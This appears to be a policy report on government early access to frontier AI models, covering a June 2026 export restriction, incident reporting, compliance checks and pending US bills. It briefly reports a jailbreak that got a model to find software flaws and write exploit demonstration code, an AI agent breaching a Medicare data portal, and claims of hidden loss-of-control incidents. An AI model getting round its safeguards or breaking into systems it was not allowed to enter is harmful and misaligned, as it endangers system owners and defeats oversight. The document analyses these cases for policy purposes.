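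Adding partners also increases the risk that an attacker will get in through one of them, so a government can't answer the charge of favouritism simply by making everyone a partner. As an invented example, suppose each partner independently has a 0.5% chance per month of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such failure in a month is then about 22% with 50 partners and about 63% with 200.

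To answer the objection, the function-based criteria that the Federation of American Scientists wants would have to cover at least the following:

- **Reach.** How many people or essential services depend on the applicant's software or network?
- **Ability to repair.** Can it patch a serious flaw within days?
- **Security.** Can it control who uses the model and keep records of what they do?
- **Permitted use.** Will it use the model only for defence until general release?
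- **Duty to share.** Will it report flaws in other people's software to those who can fix them?

Company size, political contacts and past investment in the developer would not count. Rejected applicants should get reasons and a quick appeal, and the exclusive period should have an end date.

Small organisations would still struggle with the second criterion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the executive order repeatedly mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and calls for a grant programme for using AI to find flaws. Since finding flaws is no longer the hard part, the money would probably do more good if it paid people to check reports and write patches, especially for volunteer maintainers, who gain little from access to a model that produces more reports.

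### The export restriction of June 2026

Early knowledge can also lead a government to restrict a model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either version.

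Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor. They had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

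| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models; Anthropic suspends them |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that American officials, UK AISI and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence.

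Anthropic then tried the tasks from the Amazon method on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the restriction prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But it also did substantial harm, because partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence lost access for two weeks.

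Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and the government may have known something it did not share. Just Security notes that the directive is not public, which makes the decision hard to judge. A pause of a few days to check an alarming report about a widely available model would have been defensible, but keeping the model offline for 19 days needed better evidence than anyone has published.

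The legal argument was also unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

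To get the restriction lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company promised the government more early access and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an "uneasy truce".

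The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two questions. It might score high on the third, because it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A simple average could therefore make it look moderately dangerous. It would be better to ask first how much ability a jailbreak adds, because one that gives attackers nothing new mostly just embarrasses the developer, even if it is very easy to use.

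The case may also discourage reporting. A researcher who finds a small weakness may hesitate to tell officials if the result could be a worldwide shutdown. Officials could reduce this risk by promising to have a second team repeat the finding and to hear the developer's reply before they restrict anything.

### Who tests first

The June order also affected allies. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but a ban on all foreign nationals would, on its face, have covered British officials too. The 26 June exemption was for selected partners, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

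In September there were reports that Washington had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI. Kelly reported a gap in British access the same month. That gap has since ended, at least in part, but it is unclear whether American agencies tested later models before UK AISI did.

The United States has some good reasons to want priority. The companies are American, some tests use classified information, and officials may want to decide on security measures before more people get the model. But if one country has to finish testing before the other starts, the second may have little time left. If American testers took 25 days of a 30-day period, the British would have five, enough to test only one subject properly. They would also find any problem too late for the developer to do much about it.

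Britain and the United States could start testing on the same day and keep their classified tests separate. The joint tests of 2024 showed that their two institutes could work on one model together, and UK AISI has since built some of the hardest cyber tests available. A second team can also catch the first team's mistakes. The main drawbacks are the extra computing and another set of people with access, which seem small given that British and American hospitals run much of the same software.

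The two governments could agree to tell each other about any serious result within a day, even if they share the full records later. Other allies, most of which have no early access, could then get a short warning listing the affected systems and recommended precautions. They can prepare without seeing the test questions.

### The Medicare breach

Governments also need to know what a model has already done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

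A notice about the model would not have helped Australia much. It might have included the training compute, the release date and an estimate of the model's hacking skill, and it would have gone to the American or European authorities. Australian officials needed to know which system the agent had entered, when, what data it had reached and whether it could still get in. Early access has the same limitation, since testers can discover that agents sometimes break into systems but can't tell a particular victim that its system has been breached.

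Developers should therefore have a separate duty to report incidents, first to the owner of the affected system. A reasonable deadline for the initial report would be 72 hours after the developer has good grounds to suspect a breach, with details to follow. Developers could send the same report to the victim's national cyber agency and copy their own government.

The threshold for telling a victim should also be much lower than the one for telling a regulator about catastrophic risk. California's incident rule probably would not cover a breach with minor effects, but the owner of a health database can't know the effects are minor until somebody tells it to look. If OpenAI itself discovered the breach late, it would have needed better monitoring of its agents as well as a reporting deadline.

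## Checking compliance and deciding whether to compel it

Every scheme described so far depends mainly on developers reporting honestly and on time. Officials can miss a model in at least five ways, four of which have public examples.

| How officials miss a model | Public example |
|---|---|
| The developer splits or undercounts a run | No confirmed case |
| The developer uses the model only internally | OpenAI's mathematics model, still months from release in August 2025 |
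| The developer never joins the scheme | Meta, which had no US testing agreement in June 2026 |
| The model is foreign or open-weight | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed after its release |
| The developer releases the model before officials have tested it | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 |

A developer can undercount without lying, for instance by treating pretraining and later training as separate runs that each stay below the threshold. The reported total also depends heavily on what the developer counts. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, but explained in its technical report that this figure covered only the final run, not earlier research and trial runs.

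Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would remove most of this ambiguity. Its 10^26 threshold covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A small model distilled from a larger one could still stay below it.

Chinese models are harder to cover. The White House framework excludes open-weight models, and leading Chinese developers usually release their models with open weights. A compulsory American law could penalise a Chinese company's sales in the United States, but it could not make the company hand over a model in China before release. Officials therefore have to rely on intelligence, forecasts and quick testing once the weights are public.

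### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. It called the release experimental but opened the model to users of its free service within days. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google told TIME that it had kept its commitments, but that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release.

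Google could point to the wording in its defence. Under the Seoul text, companies were to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, which is not a promise of early access. Sunak's 2023 announcement was similarly loose. But the purpose of both commitments was fairly clear, and British testers could not have helped Google fix a problem before the model's public release.

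Above all, a future agreement needs to deal with companies labeling releases "experimental." If access has to begin a set number of days before release, release should mean the first use by anyone outside the company and its testers, whatever the company calls it.

UK AISI has had other disappointments. Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute had not been able to test most leading models before release, five months after companies discussed such testing at Bletchley Park. Reports emerged in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from it. The institute did get access to many models in between, so the voluntary system works much of the time, but it can't guarantee officials access to the model they most want to see.

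### What each check can find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' customer records | An unfamiliar customer renting thousands of chips for weeks | Developers with their own machines |
| Registers of chips and data centres | Who has enough hardware for a large run | What the hardware is doing |
| Satellite images and power data | An undeclared site, or a busy one that should be quiet | Whether the site is training a model or serving customers |
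| Measurements of the workload | Signs of training at a known site | Training that looks like ordinary use |
| Whistleblowers | A hidden model or a suppressed test result | Anything employees do not know or are afraid to report |
| Audits | Differences between a company's records and its reports | Anything outside the auditor's instructions |

Cloud records are most useful when one office can combine them. A developer could train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by renting equal capacity from three cloud companies. Each company would see only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so under a reporting threshold of 10^26 none of them would have to report the run. Officials could catch it by setting a lower threshold for providers and adding up each customer's totals across them. An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have made one Commerce Department office responsible for working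 with developers, large data centres and cloud providers (Senator Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Such an office could compare reports from all three groups.

A bill that has little to do with AI safety might provide better power data. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) would make every data centre that draws 25 megawatts or more report its electricity use each year. New sites would have to send estimates at least 180 days before opening, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). If each H100 chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, 25 megawatts could power roughly 18,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take more than five months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the bill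 would cover any single site that could reach that total faster with H100s.

To work out what the chips are doing, a data centre's owner can measure traffic between machines, memory use and minute-to-minute changes in power without reading the customer's data. Electricity use alone does not show this. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange updates in a steady rhythm for weeks. When a company serves customers, traffic rises and falls with the working day, and the machines can operate more independently. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time writing answers, as it would for a customer. These measurements therefore become less reliable as developers shift compute from pretraining to later stages of training.

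Employees are probably the best source on a model that a company has never mentioned in public. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But a government can't control when an employee comes forward, and that employee may have seen only part of the project.

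Auditors can check more systematically. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. Licensed private verifiers would also assess the very largest developers. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This rule would give verifiers a good reason to report problems. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI industry.

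An auditor's instructions matter as much as its independence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a similar audit that OpenAI has proposed would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. She suggests that developers also file a confidential, unredacted version of the report with a regulator.

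Like other size conditions, the revenue condition in the House bill could exempt a well-funded newcomer. The same commentary mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. The bill would not require a company like that to hire an auditor if it had almost no revenue.

### Comparing a declared run with its site

Suppose a developer declares one training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the US threshold. It says the run took place over 90 days at a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation the site could have performed:

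100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The declared run accounts for 29% of that. The other 2.2 × 10^26 would be enough for two more runs above the threshold. Utilisation is a guess, so officials should repeat the calculation with a lower figure. At 30%, the site could have performed 2.3 × 10^26, which still leaves 1.4 × 10^26 unexplained.

This is only a reason to ask questions, because the site may have been serving customers or the chips may have been idle. Officials could start with the electricity records. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the full site would draw about 140 megawatts. If it drew close to that for all 90 days, the chips were not idle. The developer should then be able to produce customer records or logs of other work that account for most of the difference. If it can't, an inspector could ask for the workload measurements.

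The same arithmetic can reveal an undeclared data centre. If the developer had declared a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the same chips and dates, the chips would have needed to run at 64% utilisation without interruption. That is high for a very large run, so officials should ask whether the developer used a second data centre.

A cross-check like this works only if officials get the chip count from someone other than the developer. Otherwise a company that wants to hide a run can understate both numbers and keep them consistent.

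### What existing law allows

The Biden administration relied for its reporting rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether the section applied, arguing that the Act concerns production rather than restriction and that AI did not present a national emergency.

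*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) finds those arguments legally dubious. Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. Presidents have used the Act to order face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic and to supply California with natural gas during its electricity crisis. A reporting rule also doesn't directly restrict companies, which can file a report and carry on training.

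The critics might have had a stronger case if they had argued that the rule was a new use of section 705. The Commerce Department had mostly used the section to survey particular industries, and its last survey of AI was in 1994. Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis" about products that companies had not yet made. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order the following January, so no court seems to have settled whether the rule was lawful.

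Section 705 would be a weak legal basis even if a court upheld its use. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and the renewal in force in 2024 ran only to September 2025. The section also covers obtaining information, and a working copy of a model would be hard to classify as information. The government has several other powers, and Bullock and colleagues think it could plausibly use most of them in some way.

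| Power | Possible use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a model | Little help with a model that only Americans use |
| Emergency economic powers | Impose sanctions on people or companies | The president has to declare an emergency |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require notice or access from suppliers | No hold over a company that does not want the money |
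| Consumer protection law | Study the industry and act against deceptive practices | Unlikely to support licensing |
| Section 606(c) of the Communications Act | Seize or shut down equipment in a national emergency | Drastic, and unlikely to be used |

Contract conditions look like the most practical way to require early access. Export controls can be blunt, as when Commerce's June order led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. Consumer protection law might help if a company publicly promised to let officials test a model and then did not, because it might have deceived its customers. But that would be a new kind of case, and it would come after the release.

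Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing powers cannot support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. Congress would have to create one.

### The bills and the design without a veto

Warner has sponsored two bills that would make early access compulsory. He introduced the first, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 (S.5061), in July. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass the second, which had no number yet. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

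A third design comes from a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block its release. People sometimes mistake this design for a bill. The closest bill, S.5061, would assign the evaluations to the NSA instead.

| | S.5061 | Bill blocked on 29 September | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets access** | NSA | New AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | CAISI |
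| **When** | At least 21 days before release | At least 45 days before release | Before release, with a deadline for CAISI |
| **Which models** | Those that perform well, or could after changes, on seriously dangerous tasks | New models from frontier developers | Threshold left undefined |
| **Government's power** | Guidance that developers can ignore | Enforceable technical standards and security controls | Evaluation without a veto |
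| **If tests are unfinished** | No bar on release | Unclear | Developer can release |

Warner's September bill would also require developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The result therefore shows very little about how a majority would have voted.

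Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing number of state laws, and was working on his own bill with Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the same proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

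Support for compulsion extends beyond Democrats. On the day Cruz blocked the bill, Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before deployment. His own 2025 bill, S.2938, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing and fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

The penalty in S.5061 is much smaller, a minimum of $100,000 for each day a model is available without the NSA's guidance. A company that skipped the process for a month might pay $3 million, less than a twentieth of the cost Heim and Koessler estimated for a single run of 10^26 FLOP. The attorney general would also have to give the company seven days to comply before enforcing anything. A developer might be able to launch its model, wait for the attorney general's letter, and only then give the NSA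 access. Officials would then lose all 21 days they were meant to have before the launch.

An advantage of OpenAI's design is that a slow or understaffed agency could not hold up a release indefinitely, and no official could veto a product for political reasons. But Khan points out that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would be effective only for models CAISI could evaluate in time. If five developers each released a frontier model every seven weeks, CAISI would have to evaluate about 37 models a year. At 30 days each, it would have about three in testing at any time. By May 2026 it was averaging about two evaluations a month.

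At a minimum, the deadline should start only when CAISI has working access to the right version, so that a developer can't use up the period with technical delays. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, went further. It would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails testing, an approach modeled on aviation safety.

### The arguments over compulsion

The first argument for compulsion is that some companies stay out of voluntary schemes. Meta had no agreement almost two years after OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs, and a developer that does not care about government goodwill has no reason to volunteer. Supporters of voluntary access can fairly reply that most large American developers joined without a law. But the developers that join easily would probably have tested their models carefully anyway.

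Even companies that join have weak incentives to comply when doing so could lower their share price. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the September bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Asked the same day why technology leaders should be trusted to do so, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." A better answer is that a scandal would also hurt the share price. That argument works better for dangers the public would quickly notice than for a test result nobody outside the company knows about.

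A legal requirement could also fix late notice, but only if the duty starts at the right point. Both of Warner's access periods are counted back from a model's release or entry into commerce, so they might never apply to a model that stays inside the company. A duty that begins with wide internal use would apply even if the model were never released.

Opponents worry about cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier House draft. A notice costs little compared with a frontier training run, but government access can be expensive if it delays a product. A developer that released a frontier model every seven weeks and had to submit each one 45 days before release would almost always have a finished model under review. Giving the government access while the developer is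 using the model internally would avoid much of this delay.

The objection about leaks is stronger against some designs than others. S.5061 would require developers to provide the model weights and all the software needed to run them. The government would then hold its own copy of every leading American model, which would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. Most tests do not need the weights, so a law could require them only when testers show that lesser access would not be enough.

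Another fear is that officials will approve their friends' models and obstruct everyone else's. The summer of 2026 gave people reason to worry. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, calls the government's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "haphazard". But the system was nominally voluntary then, and a statute with published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court would leave less room for favouritism than private requests from the White House do. Khan adds that an agency changing binding rules would normally have to consult the public and justify each change. None of this would stop a determined administration, so a power to block releases needs much stronger safeguards than a power to test.

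Companies might also move abroad. A law that applies to models sold in the United States would still reach them, much as the EU's does, and few developers would give up American customers to avoid a 45-day test. Moving would also be slow, because a large data centre takes more than a year to build and the United States controls exports of advanced chips. The risk is greater for a model that a company trains and uses only abroad, since it might never enter the American market.

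Staying just below a compute threshold is easier than moving, and the FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse over time. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Congress should let the department lower the threshold too.

Most of these objections apply much more strongly to a government veto, or to handing over model weights, than to compulsory notice and testing. Congress could therefore require notice and access first and debate the veto separately. It should be more careful about overriding state laws, which OpenAI's blueprint and the Senate negotiators' draft would both do. Khan warns that methods for measuring some of the most serious risks do not exist yet and that building the federal system could take years. If the state laws lapsed on the day a federal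 bill passed, California would lose reports it already receives, and the federal government might have nothing ready to replace them.
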